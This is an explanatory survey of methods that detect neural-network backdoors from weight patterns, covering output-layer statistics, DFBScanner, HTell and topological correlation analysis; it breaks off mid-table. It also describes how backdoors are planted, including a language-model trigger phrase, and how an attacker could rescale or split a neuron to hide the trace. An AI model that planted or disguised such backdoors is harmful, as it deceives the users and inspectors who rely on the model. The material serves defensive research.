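# Detecting backdoors in neural networks by inspecting connection patterns in their weights

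## What a backdoor is and why it may leave a trace in the weights

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is hidden behaviour in a neural network that appears only when the input contains a feature chosen by the attacker, known as the trigger. The trigger may be a sticker on a road sign, a few altered pixels or an odd phrase at the start of a question. The behaviour it sets off is called the payload. Without the trigger, the network works as well as its owner expects.

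In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) applied the attack to image classifiers. They built a detector of US traffic signs that classified a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever a small sticker was on it. They then photographed a stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

Language models can have the same kind of fault. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. When the words "Quartz ledger:" come before the question, the models agree with the user instead. That backdoor produces only flattery, but *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a more worrying case, in which an intrusion detector lets an attacker's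 traffic through if it contains a hidden mark. This is the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoors.

### Neurons, layers and weights

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies every one of them by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice of function keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero, written max(0, s). A layer is a set of neurons that work side by side on the same inputs, and its outputs become the inputs of the next layer. In symbols, layer i computes

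a_i = φ(W_i a_{i−1} + b_i)

where a_{i−1} holds the incoming numbers, W_i the weights, b_i the biases, and φ is the non-linear function. The matrix W_i has one row for each neuron and one column for each incoming number, so every entry is the strength of a single connection. In a classifier the last layer produces one score per class. The highest score decides the answer, and its lead over the runner-up is the margin.

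A training algorithm sets these weights. It usually starts from random values, compares the network's outputs with the correct labels on many examples, and adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the error. Fine-tuning continues this process on new data, starting from an existing model called the base model.

Attackers usually create a backdoor by poisoning the training examples. For a classifier of handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues took a fraction of the training images, brightened one or a few pixels in the bottom right corner, changed the labels and retrained the network. Poisoned images amounting to 10 per cent of the training set were enough to create the backdoor. The network learns the bright pixel in the same way as it learns the loop of a 6, because both are regularities that help reduce the training error.

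An attacker with access to a model's weights can insert a backdoor using almost no data. Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, an attack that changes a few matrices of a language model using 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. It often succeeds on nearly all inputs that contain the trigger.

### How a poisoned model reaches its user

Few organisations train large models from scratch, and backdoor attacks exploit their reliance on others. In outsourced training, a user sends a network design and a set of examples to a contractor, who returns the trained weights. The user measures accuracy on examples withheld from the contractor and accepts the model if it reaches an agreed figure. The contractor can therefore set the weights in any way that reaches that figure.

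Backdoors can also spread through public repositories. If a user downloads a backdoored model and adapts it to a related task, the backdoor may remain. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of their poisoned US sign detector on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The new network reached 74.9 per cent accuracy on ordinary Swedish signs, slightly better than one adapted from a clean model, but only 61.6 per cent when the sticker was present. TrojAI's designers considered a similar route, in which someone takes a well-known model from the Hugging Face hub, fine-tunes a backdoor into it and uploads it again under a similar name.

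For a language model, the download may be only a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of added weights that fine-tunes the model without changing its original ones. *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2024) warns that users fetch such adapters from public hubs without knowing what is in them. A backdoor can also get in without a malicious trainer. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks on training data, includes the case of a user who controls the whole training process but collects examples from sources an attacker has tampered with.

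It is unclear how often backdoor attacks happen. In January 2026, Reese and colleagues reported that hidden triggers were not being seen in the wild, and that running TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories had revealed no coordinated attack. However, the detectors could have missed some backdoors.

### Why ordinary testing misses it

The standard check on a classifier is its accuracy on new examples, but these come from ordinary data, which do not contain the trigger. Gu and colleagues trained 90 poisoned digit classifiers, one for every way of turning one digit into another. On clean images, their error rates were at most 0.17 percentage points above that of the unpoisoned network, and some were lower, so a user who saw only these results would have had no reason to reject any of the classifiers. On images with the bright pixel, the poisoned classifiers gave the attacker's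 chosen answer at least 99.91 per cent of the time.

A tester has almost no chance of finding a text trigger by luck. One of Khilar's models has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens (words and word-pieces), and the trigger "Quartz ledger:" takes up four of them. There are about 5.8 × 10^18 sequences of that length, and the tester does not know the trigger's length. The tester also does not know what misbehaviour to look for. A model that sometimes agrees with a mistaken user might be poisoned or just mediocre.

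### A toy network

A network small enough to work through by hand shows why the weights might reveal a backdoor that testing misses. Suppose a classifier sorts road signs into three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. Given a photograph of a stop sign, the parts of the network that do normal classification produce scores of 5, 2 and 1, so "stop" wins by a margin of 3, which is about typical for this network.

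Now an attacker adds one hidden neuron. Its input x is 1 if the sticker is present and 0 if it is not, and it computes

h = max(0, 5x − 4).

Its output is added to the speed-limit score with a weight of 10. Without the sticker, 5 × 0 − 4 is −4, which the function turns into 0. With the sticker, 5 × 1 − 4 is 1, so the speed-limit score rises by 10.

| The same stop sign | x | h | Stop | Speed limit | Warning | Answer |
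|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| without sticker | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 1 | stop, by 3 |
| with sticker | 1 | 1 | 5 | 12 | 1 | speed limit, by 7 |

The zero in the first row is exact, so on any test set without stickers, this network gives identical scores to one without the extra neuron. The bias of −4 also makes the backdoor somewhat harder to find. If x measured how closely a patch resembles the sticker, on a scale from 0 to 1, the neuron would output zero for any x below 0.8, and a tester who tried a roughly similar sticker would see no effect.

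The weight of 10 is harder to hide. A backdoor may leave a trace because one small feature has to override everything else in every picture where it appears, so its influence on the target class (the label that triggered inputs receive) must be well above the ordinary margin. In the toy network, the trace is visible in three ways.

The first place to look is the weights that enter the output layer. If all the others lie between −1 and 1, the speed-limit class stands out because one of its incoming weights is 10. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar pattern in real networks, where the final-layer weights of the target class often had a distribution clearly distinguishable from those of the other classes. Finding it took no data and very little computation.

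The same neuron also stands out as part of a path. Multiplying the weights along the route from the trigger through the hidden neuron to the speed-limit score gives 5 × 10 = 50. If ordinary weights are no larger than 1, an ordinary two-step path has a product of at most 1. Networks that learn a backdoor from data can develop something like this route. In the traffic-sign detector, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last layer that scans the image for local patterns) that were active only when the trigger was in the picture. They multiplied the weights leading into those neurons by 20 and adapted the network to Swedish signs again. Accuracy on signs with the sticker fell from 61.6 to 45.1 per cent, while accuracy on clean signs fell much less, from 74.9 to 68.3. So the backdoor depended a good deal on the connections into a few neurons, although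 the experimenters found those neurons by using the trigger, which an inspector would not know.

Suppose the attacker started from a public base model in which the hidden neuron was idle. Subtracting each of the base model's weight matrices from the matching matrix in the suspect model gives the weight difference, ΔW. In the toy case, ΔW is zero almost everywhere. Only the hidden neuron's row has changed in the first layer, and only the speed-limit class's row in the output layer. In real fine-tuning, most weights shift a little and, as Khilar points out, most of ΔW concerns the ordinary task. But the subtraction still removes everything learned before fine-tuning, which is nearly all of what a large model contains.

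An attacker can also disguise the trace without changing what the network does. For example, the attacker can replace the neuron with max(0, 50x − 40) and lower its outgoing weight from 10 to 1. The outputs stay the same, but the weight into the speed-limit class now looks ordinary. The path product is still 50, so an inspector who follows whole paths would catch the neuron even if an inspection of the last layer missed it. Alternatively, the attacker can split the neuron into ten copies of the original, each with an outgoing weight of 1. Together they still add 10 to the score, but no path product now exceeds 5, and the change from the base model covers ten rows in the first layer instead of one.

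Nothing in training on poisoned data favors a backdoor that is easy to see in the weights. Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters devoted to the trigger in their digit classifier but none in their traffic-sign detector, perhaps because the stickers used as triggers appeared at many sizes and angles and the network had to recognize them using several layers. Cryptographic proofs show that no efficient method can detect backdoors in certain specially constructed networks.

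### Four kinds of connection

No single established method goes by the name "pattern connectivity". Cinà and colleagues sort more than 70 defences into six families, and none of them has that name. The nearest family is "model inspection", which takes a finished model and returns a verdict on whether someone has compromised it. Liu and colleagues use the term "weight analysis" for the part of such work that looks for signs of a backdoor in the parameters. What the words "pattern connectivity" do describe is a group of methods that look for regularities in how the parts of a network, or whole networks, are linked through their weights. These methods examine four kinds of connection:

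- connections into the output layer, where the weights of one class may differ from those of the rest;
- connections among neurons, where a backdoor may form an unusually strong path or tie together units that otherwise have little to do with each other;
- the relation between a fine-tuned model and its base, where the weight difference may point in a few telling directions;
- the relation between separately trained models, which a path of low error through the space of possible weights can often join, a finding known as mode connectivity.

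The first three correspond to the three views of the toy network. The fourth has no counterpart there because it concerns two complete sets of weights and the models between them.

All of these methods assume the network has a standard design. An attacker can also build hidden behaviour into the architecture, for example with a malicious activation function, but TrojAI excluded this case on the grounds that a buyer can compare the design with the published one.

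### What "without retraining" allows, and what an inspector needs

Inspection without retraining leaves the suspect model's weights unchanged, so the inspector does not fine-tune the model, prune its neurons or try to repair it. Liu and colleagues similarly distinguish detection, which decides whether a model has a backdoor, from defence, which tries to neutralise a backdoor whether or not anyone has confirmed that it exists.

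The restriction applies only to the suspect model. Building the detector may still involve a lot of training. One common design extracts numerical features from the weights of many models and trains a classifier on them to separate clean models from backdoored ones. An inspector may also fine-tune clean copies of the base model to learn how much clean fine-tunes differ from each other. The restriction also allows the inspector to run the suspect on inputs. A weights-only method is stricter, because it reads the suspect's parameters without ever running it. Khilar's method is weights-only in this sense, even though it runs the base model, which the inspector already trusts.

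Defense methods differ a good deal in what they require. Cinà and colleagues list four things a defender may have: the training data, a separate set of clean examples, control over the training process, and the model's parameters. Someone who inspects a downloaded model generally has the parameters but neither the training data nor control over training. Which methods they can use depends on what else they have, such as clean examples.

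Inspection requires at least the suspect model's weights. An inspector who has nothing else must look for anomalies within that one model by comparing its classes, neurons or layers with one another. An inspector who also has clean inputs can record which neurons are active together, but these inputs don't contain the trigger, so the backdoor may stay inactive.

Detecting a backdoor is much easier when the inspector has a trusted copy of the base model that the suspect was fine-tuned from. Reese and colleagues explain that networks trained from different random starting points end up with very different weights, while fine-tunes of one base stay close to it, so the inspector can probe the difference for odd behaviour. Because a shared base would make the task easier, TrojAI trained its test models from scratch where it could. The inspector must also know which base the suspect came from and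 have reason to trust that base. Khilar's method also needs a few clean fine-tunes of the same base (five are enough) and a separate clean model as the reference.

The most expensive requirement is a large collection of models of the same general kind, each labelled as clean or backdoored. TrojAI released 1,000 such training models for its first round, on image classifiers, in 2020, and 12 for a round on large language models in 2024. It released fewer partly to push research teams towards detectors that generalise, and partly because of the cost of producing language models.

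### How to measure attacks and detectors

Two numbers describe a backdoored model. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs, without the trigger, that it handles correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write them for a classifier f as

clean accuracy = Pr[f(x) = y]

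attack success rate = Pr[f(T(x)) = t]

where x is a test input, y its correct label, T(x) the same input with the trigger added, and t the target class. An attacker wants both to be high. Khilar's working backdoors have a success rate near 1.00 and a clean accuracy of about 0.88, the same as that of the unpoisoned models.

The attack success rate is inflated if the test set includes inputs that already belong to the target class, because the attack will appear to succeed on them even when the model is clean. With ten equally common classes, this alone gives a clean model a rate of about 10 per cent.

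Other measures describe the detector, which usually gives each model a suspicion score and flags every model above some threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of backdoored models that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

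Suppose three backdoored models score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a backdoored model with a clean one, and the backdoored model scores higher in eight of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A threshold of 0.55 catches two of the three backdoors with no false alarms. Lowering it to just below 0.4 catches the third but also flags the clean model that scored 0.5.

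TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes very heavily, so the research teams spent much of their effort adjusting their stated probabilities instead of improving detection. Switching to AUROC fixed that problem, but a high AUROC shows only that a good threshold exists for one particular collection of models. It doesn't show that anyone could have chosen that threshold in advance or that it would suit the next collection.

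The TrojAI programme had trouble with false positives. A network can look much like a backdoored one if it is badly trained and keeps confusing two classes, or if it is easily fooled by adversarial examples, which are inputs altered after training to exploit weaknesses in a model without a backdoor. TrojAI's organisers tried to reduce the confusion by making their test models accurate and robust, but it persisted.

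A detector's false-positive rate matters more when backdoors are rare. About half of TrojAI's models had a backdoor. If instead 10 models in 10,000 had one, a detector that caught all 10 and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the rest would produce about 510 alarms, roughly 500 of them false.

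## Unusual connections into the output layer

A classifier's output layer takes little compute to inspect because it is small. In a ResNet18 (a common image network) that sorts pictures into ten classes, it has only 5,120 of the roughly 11 million weights. Every triggered input also has to pass through this layer to reach the target class, whatever the trigger looks like.

### How poisoning changes one class's weights

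The reason to expect larger weights for the target class comes from the training rule. Let z be the list of features that the earlier layers pass to the output layer, and W_i the row of weights for class i. As Fields and colleagues point out, each training example changes that row by a small step:

W_i ← W_i + η(y_i − p_i)z

Here η is the step size, y_i is 1 if the example's label is class i and 0 otherwise, and p_i is the probability the network currently gives to class i. The bracket is positive only when the label is i, so each row gains some of the features of its own class and loses some of the features of all the others.

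Poisoning breaks this pattern for one class. A stop sign with a sticker on it still looks mostly like a stop sign, but it is now labeled "speed limit". Suppose there are three features, for an octagon, a circle and a sticker, with values z = (2, 0, 1), and the network gives "speed limit" a probability of 0.1. With a step size of 0.1, the speed-limit row gains 0.1 × 0.9 × (2, 0, 1) = (0.18, 0, 0.09). Poisoned warning signs add their own features to the same row. The target row thus gains features from every class in the data, while each other row gains features only from its own class. In many image networks, the features have passed through max(0, s) and can't be negative, so these gains raise the target row's average.

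This argument is plausible but unproven. Training on clean stop signs lowers the octagon weight in the speed-limit row again, and the derivation doesn't show how much of the increase remains. It also assumes that the trigger works on images of every class and covers only a small part of each.

### Trojan Signatures and Dixon's Q

The 2021 method turns this expectation into a test. The inspector averages the weights in each row of the output layer, sorts the averages, and computes

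Q = (largest − second largest) / (largest − smallest).

This is Dixon's Q, a statistic for deciding whether one value in a small sample is an outlier. If Q is above a chosen threshold, the inspector flags the model and names the class with the largest average as the likely target.

For example, if a classifier has five classes with average weights of 0.010, 0.012, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.090, the gap between the two largest is 0.070 and the range is 0.080, so Q = 0.070/0.080 = 0.875. For five items, Florida State University's *Critical Values for the Rejection of Quotient Q* lists 0.642 at 90 per cent confidence, 0.710 at 95 per cent and 0.821 at 99 per cent. The fifth class is therefore an outlier at all three levels. If its average had been 0.030, Q would have been 0.010/0.020 = 0.5, and the model would have passed.

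Multiplying every weight by the same number leaves Q unchanged, so the test works on networks whose weights differ in scale. The published confidence levels are less dependable here because they require the ordinary values to follow a bell curve, which training doesn't guarantee. The university's table also stops at ten items, and many classifiers have more classes. For their main results, Fields and colleagues instead measured the error rates that different thresholds produced on collections of models.

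The largest collection came from TrojAI and held 174 backdoored and 502 clean image classifiers from seven architecture families. When the trigger was a small coloured polygon, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2 per cent of the backdoored models and flagged 3.8 per cent of the clean ones. For triggers that applied an Instagram filter to the whole image, the paper gives two different miss rates at a false-positive rate of 9 per cent, 2 per cent in the text and 16.3 per cent in the table of error rates. The headline claim of 98 per cent detection with under 4 per cent false positives matches only the polygon results.

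On German traffic signs, the test correctly separated all 40 backdoored models from 20 clean ones. It also identified the target class in face-recognition and speech-recognition networks whose attackers had designed the trigger around neurons in an already trained model. It failed on a network that estimates people's ages. The attack raised the target class's average there too, but from an unusually low starting value, so the class did not stand out.

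### Why the average is not enough

The 2021 method did much worse in later tests on more varied models. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean image classifiers, using the best threshold for each combination of architecture and dataset. The method detected 64 per cent of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 11 per cent of the clean ones. It caught every backdoored GoogLeNet but failed on vision transformers and on PreactResNet18, a close relative of ResNet18.

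The reason is that a network can favour the target class in several ways. Let δ be the change that the trigger makes to the features z. To send a triggered input to target class t by a margin of at least Δ, the output layer must satisfy, for every other class j,

(W_t − W_j)·z + (W_t − W_j)·δ + (b_t − b_j) ≥ Δ.

Training can achieve this by making the target row larger, by turning it towards δ, or by raising the target's bias b_t. The row average may not reflect the second change and never reflects the third. In a ResNet18 whose trigger was a faint picture blended into the whole image, the target class's bias became the largest, while its weights showed no clear overall increase. In some PreactResNet18 models, the target row had a long tail of negative weights, which lowered its average.

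Whether the target's row is larger than the others depends on how one measures size. In *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*, Gu, Javidi and colleagues (2024) measured each row's length, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. In their poisoned models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the target row was consistently shorter than the others. This is compatible with the 2021 result because a row can have a higher average weight and still be shorter. For example, (0.1, 0.1) has a higher average than (1, −1) but is a tenth as long.

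The same experiments suggest looking for rows of unequal length instead of large rows. When training continues long after a classifier has fitted all its examples, the rows tend towards equal lengths and equal angles, a process known as neural collapse. Poisoning disturbs this process. On a dataset with 100 classes, the spread of row lengths relative to their mean rose from 0.009 in a clean model to 0.017 with 1 per cent of the data poisoned and 0.053 with 5 per cent. But a clean traffic-sign model had a spread of 0.18, so no single threshold would suit both datasets.

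### Thirteen indicators of the final layer

DFBScanner, the detector that Yu, Fang and colleagues introduced in May 2026, replaces the single average with 13 indicators, each of which gives one number per class. Four of them show the range of what it measures:

- Concentration is the variance of the weights in a row. A high value may mean that the row has to serve both ordinary features and the trigger.
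- Energy is the mean of the squared weights, converted into shares that add up to 1 across the classes. It picks up rows in which large positive and negative weights cancel out in the average.
- Direction is the average of 1 minus the cosine of the angle between one row and each row in the layer. A row tuned to a trigger may point in an unusual direction even if its size is normal.
- Certainty is based on K/(K + S), where K is the number of classes and S the sum of the row's weights. The detector rescales this fraction across the classes and subtracts it from 1, so a large sum gives a high certainty.

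The others are the mean, its absolute value, the standard deviation, the average absolute weight, the length, the bias and three combinations of weights and bias. Many of the indicators overlap. For example, energy ranks the classes in the same order as length, and certainty normally ranks them in the same order as the mean. By the paper's definitions, the thirteenth indicator equals one of the other combinations, because the final rescaling cancels the only difference between them.

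DFBScanner also measures how far each class lies from the rest, which brings the total to 62 indicators. It then keeps a subset that works well for the given architecture and dataset, rescales those indicators to run from 0 to 1, and averages them into a profile with one score per class. If this profile is not similar enough to the average profile of clean models, DFBScanner flags the suspect model and identifies the highest-scoring class as the target.

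Inspecting one model this way takes about a millisecond on an ordinary processor, not counting the time to load it. Neural Cleanse, an older detector that tries to reconstruct a trigger for each class, needed more than 24 hours for a model with 200 classes. Unlike the 2021 test, however, DFBScanner needs preparation. Yu, Fang and colleagues trained 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to choose its indicators and thresholds, so DFBScanner is partly a detector trained on many models.

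They also tried the method without those models, by mixing a few backdoored classifiers into a larger clean collection and looking for profiles unlike the rest. With three backdoored models for each architecture and dataset, the method found 51 of the 54 backdoored models and flagged none of the 382 clean ones. It still requires many models of the same design trained on the same task, most of them clean.

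### Sending random vectors through the output head

A second detector from May 2026, HTell, appears in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* by Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026). HTell skips the part of the network that processes images and feeds random vectors directly into the head, the final block that turns features into class scores. It needs no real images, but it is not a weights-only method because it measures how the head responds to inputs.

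HTell draws each entry of a random vector uniformly from between 0 and 1 if the network's features are never negative, and from a normal distribution centred on zero if they take both signs. It then averages the probability that the head gives each class over all the vectors. These averages should be fairly even for a clean head, while a backdoored head tends to give the target class a higher one. HTell flags the model if the highest average exceeds a threshold set for that architecture. For PreactResNet18, it combines the squared probabilities instead of averaging the raw ones, which gives more weight to a few very strong responses.

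A short calculation shows why random vectors can reveal several kinds of change at once. Suppose the head is a single layer with D inputs, and class i has average weight m_i and bias b_i. A number drawn evenly from between 0 and 1 averages one half, so the average score of class i is

(D/2)m_i + b_i.

With 512 inputs, equal biases and the five averages from the earlier example, the suspicious class scores about 23 on average and the runner-up about 5. Nearly every random vector would be assigned to the suspicious class unless the individual weights varied enormously. A raised bias has a similar effect. With vectors drawn from a bell curve, a class's average score equals its bias, but its scores vary more if its row of weights has a larger norm, so that class scores highest more often. If the head has several layers, the random vectors pass through all of them, while DFBScanner examines only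 the last.

HTell's detection rate depends a good deal on how its random vectors are drawn. It detected 98.1 per cent of backdoored PreactResNet18 models with vectors from a normal distribution, but only 57.1 per cent with vectors from a uniform distribution. For ResNet18, it did better with uniform vectors, detecting 99.1 per cent of backdoored models compared with 81.3 per cent with normal ones.

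Both papers used handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and a 200-class set of small photographs. DFBScanner's tests covered 12 architectures and 20 types of attack, and HTell's covered 14 and 21. The architectures ranged from small convolutional networks to vision transformers, and the triggers included visible patches, slight distortions of the whole image and patterns that differed from one image to the next. The main results were:

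| Detector and test set | Backdoored / clean models | Backdoors found | Clean models flagged | Time per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 method, DFBScanner's smaller set | 1,200 / 210 | 64.1% | 11.4% | 0.23 ms |
| DFBScanner, same set | 1,200 / 210 | 97.2% | 1.0% | 1.06 ms |
| DFBScanner, full set | 4,320 / 382 | 97.2% | 4.2% | 1.05 ms |
| 2021 method, HTell's smaller set | 1,350 / 232 | 57.8% | 15.5% | 0.22 ms |
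| HTell, same set | 1,350 / 232 | 99.0% | 1.7% | 12.3 ms |
| HTell, full set | 4,850 / 426 | 99.0% | 2.1% | 12.7 ms |

DFBScanner's false-positive rate was 0.95 per cent on the smaller set, the figure given in the paper's abstract, and about four times as high on the full set. It did worst on CIFAR-10, where it found 66 per cent of the backdoors in a small six-layer network and 80 per cent in VGG16. Yu, Fang and colleagues suggest that these networks spread the anomaly over several final layers. HTell ran on a graphics card but took only slightly longer on an ordinary processor.

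These figures are probably better than an inspector could expect with unfamiliar models. The two papers share a lead author and much of their test design, and neither compares its detector with the other's. Most of the backdoored models were trained on data in which 10 per cent of the examples were poisoned. In a separate test on three sizes of ResNet, HTell found all 48 backdoors at that rate but only 43 of 48 when 1 per cent of the data was poisoned. HTell also needed 85 clean and 485 backdoored models for calibration, which Yu, Yin and colleagues acknowledge is difficult for new architectures.

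### Backdoors with no single target class

Some attackers make the trigger shift every class to the next one, so that a 3 is classified as a 4 and a 4 as a 5. Every row then receives extra features from another class, so no single row may stand out. Dixon's Q can fail even with only two target classes. If the five averages are 0.010, 0.012, 0.015, 0.088 and 0.090, the gap at the top is only 0.002 and Q is 0.025, although two rows are plainly unusual.

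The newer detectors can still detect such backdoors by comparing the whole profile with that of clean models. DFBScanner flagged all 120 models that had a backdoor of this type. A version of HTell that makes the same kind of comparison flagged 693 of 700 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 8 of 210 clean ones. This version can't identify a target class, and it requires clean models of the same design.

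It also helps with clean-label attacks, in which every poisoned image keeps its correct label. The argument from the training rule does not apply to these attacks, because training never adds features from mislabeled images of other classes to the target row. The modified HTell found 86 of 88 such backdoors but wrongly flagged 3 of 30 clean models.

### Classes of uneven size

Rows can also differ for reasons unrelated to backdoors. *Adjusting Decision Boundary for Class Imbalanced Learning* (2019) reports that the most common class in the training data usually had the longest row and the rarest class the shortest. *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Feature Model* (2024) derives the same tendency for a simplified network. A long row may therefore belong to a common class, and a short row may belong to a rare class or, based on the neural-collapse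 experiments, to a backdoor's target.

This matters for DFBScanner because length and energy were its best single indicators for most architectures. Comparing a suspect model with clean models trained on the same data removes much of the problem, since all the models share the same uneven class sizes. However, someone who downloads a model often doesn't know how many examples of each class it was trained on.

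The 2021 test worked well on one uneven dataset, the German traffic signs, where one class has 210 training examples and another has 2,250. The target row stood out whichever of these two classes the attacker targeted. However, all the clean models in that experiment had the same class sizes, so it gives little evidence about other proportions. *MM-BD* (2022), which describes a detector that looks for a class with an unusually large winning margin, found that moderate imbalance did no harm but severe imbalance made clean models look backdoored. It also reports a false alarm produced on purpose by training a clean model to have a very large margin for one class. That model still classified 91.4 per cent of test images correctly.

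### Language models

The evidence from language models is much weaker. In *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024) looked for the 2021 pattern in nine language models that attackers had fine-tuned to decide either whether a program was vulnerable or whether two pieces of code did the same thing. The triggers were small changes, such as adding a line of code with no effect. Dixon's Q is useless with only two classes because the gap equals the range, so Q is always 1. The researchers instead plotted the weights of the two classes and looked for a shift between them.

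Hussain and colleagues found no major shift in their plots, although the backdoors in the code-comparison models worked at least 97 per cent of the time. They then fine-tuned only the classification layer and froze the rest. The plots still showed no major shift, even in models where the backdoor worked more than 60 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that larger models spread the change over more weights and that subtle triggers require smaller changes. Another likely reason is that these models usually pass both positive and negative features to the output layer, so adding more of them need not raise a row's average weight. DFBScanner found 97 per cent of the backdoors in vision transformers, so a wider set of indicators can sometimes detect the trace in this kind of network. Neither of the 2026 papers tested language models.

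A model that writes text is even harder to check, because its output layer has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Khilar's model has 49,152 tokens, so a test that wrongly flagged one ordinary row in 1,000 would flag about 49 rows in a clean model. Tokens also differ greatly in how often they occur, which makes the problem of uneven classes extreme.

Often there is no target row to find. With Khilar's flattery backdoor, the favoured token changes with the question. If an attacker distributes the backdoor as a low-rank adapter that alters only the inner layers, the output layer is identical to the base model's.

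## Strong paths and correlated neurons inside the network

If a backdoor leaves the output layer unchanged, its traces must be in the earlier layers, where the weights are harder to interpret because hidden neurons don't correspond to named classes and may number in the thousands. One way to learn which neurons work together is to run the network on some inputs and record each neuron's output, or activation. Four detectors published between 2021 and 2026 take this approach. They don't retrain the suspect model, but they aren't weights-only methods because they have to run it.

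Running a suspect network has the same problem as ordinary testing, because the backdoor may stay inactive without the trigger. The four detectors address this in different ways. One alters clean images at random, and another searches for inputs that activate the most influential neurons. A third needs data that already contains the trigger, and the last prompts a language model to repeat parts of its training data.

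### Linking neurons that fire together

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, borrowed a principle from neuroscience and treated neurons that fire together as wired together, even if no weight joins them directly. They ran a set of inputs through a network and recorded every neuron's activation on each one. They then calculated a correlation ρ_ij for each pair of neurons, which is 1 if the two activations rise and fall in perfect step and near 0 if they are unrelated, and turned it into a distance:

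d_ij = 1 − ρ_ij

In the resulting graph, an edge joins every pair of neurons, and strongly correlated neurons are close together. The graph describes how the network behaves on those inputs, so different inputs can produce a different graph from the same weights.

An analyst could keep only the edges shorter than some cut-off and study what remains, but the choice of cut-off would be arbitrary. Persistent homology, a technique from topology, tries every cut-off and records how long each structure lasts. At a cut-off of 0, every neuron stands alone. As the cut-off rises, each edge appears when the cut-off reaches its length, and a triangle fills in once all three of its edges are present. The method keeps track of two kinds of structure:

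- A component is a group of neurons that edges join together. Every neuron starts as its own component, and a component dies when an edge merges it with another.
- A loop is a closed chain of edges around a hole. It is born when its last edge appears and dies when filled triangles cover the hole.

The persistence of a structure is the cut-off at which it dies minus the cut-off at which it was born.

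Suppose four neurons A, B, C and D form a ring, each at a distance of 0.2 from its two neighbours and 0.8 from the neuron opposite.

| Cut-off | Edges present | Components | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | none | 4 | 0 |
| from 0.2 to just under 0.8 | the four sides | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 and above | the four sides and both diagonals | 1 | 0 |

The loop appears at 0.2, when all four sides are present. Every triangle, such as ABC, contains two sides and a diagonal, so none can fill in until the diagonals appear at 0.8. The triangles then cover the hole and the loop dies, so its persistence is 0.6.

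These distances keep the arithmetic simple, but ordinary correlations couldn't produce them. If A is strongly correlated with B, and B with C, then A must also be fairly strongly correlated with C. If neighbours are 0.2 apart, the two diagonals can average at most 0.4, so the loop's persistence can be at most 0.2. A longer-lasting loop needs more neurons or weaker correlations between neighbours.

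### Shortcuts between early and late layers

To test whether backdoors change these structures, Zheng and colleagues trained 70 clean and 70 backdoored ResNet18 networks on handwritten digits, then ran them all on data that included images with the trigger. In the backdoored networks, components merged at shorter distances on average, which means the neurons were more strongly correlated. The most persistent loop also tended to last longer. Both differences were statistically significant at the 99 per cent level.

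The researchers then looked at which neurons formed the most persistent loops. In backdoored networks, these loops often contained an edge between a neuron near the input and one near the output, which was rare in clean networks. They call this edge a shortcut and compare it to a reflex arc. They argue that early layers can recognise a small local trigger and that the final answer then depends heavily on whether they do, so a late neuron's activation rises and falls with an early one's.

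The evidence that shortcuts are typical of backdoored networks is weaker than the evidence for persistent loops. In the appendices of *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, an edge's length is the number of layers it crosses. The longest edges in persistent loops crossed more layers on average in the backdoored networks (p = 0.017), but only about 10 of the 70 backdoored networks had clearly long shortcuts. Correlation between two neurons also doesn't show that a signal passes from one to the other, since both might respond to the same part of the image. Testing whether such a pattern causes the backdoor requires intervening on the network.

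The paper also proves that, with enough independent inputs, the measured components and loops come close to their true values for that kind of input. The number of inputs required grows with the logarithm of the number of neurons, and it quadruples when the permitted error is halved. The theorem deals with sampling error and does not prove that a backdoor must create a persistent loop, or that clean inputs would reveal such a loop.

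### A detector built on loops and components

An inspector has no images with the trigger, so Zheng and colleagues take a few clean images and make many copies of each, changing one pixel or a small patch in each copy to a random value. They build the correlation graph from these copies. Clean and backdoored networks still differed visibly, perhaps because some of the changes partly activate neurons that respond to the trigger.

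The detector summarises each graph in 12 numbers, including the greatest persistence of any loop and the average cut-off at which components die. A small neural network then learns to use these numbers to tell clean models from backdoored ones. The inspector therefore needs labelled models, as well as a few clean images for each. The researchers trained the detector on 80 per cent of the models, evaluated it on the other 20 per cent, and repeated each experiment five times.

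They compared their detector with the trigger-reconstruction method Neural Cleanse and with a classifier that used simple summaries of the same correlations. The average AUROC scores were:

| Models | Neural Cleanse | Simple correlation summaries | Topological detector |
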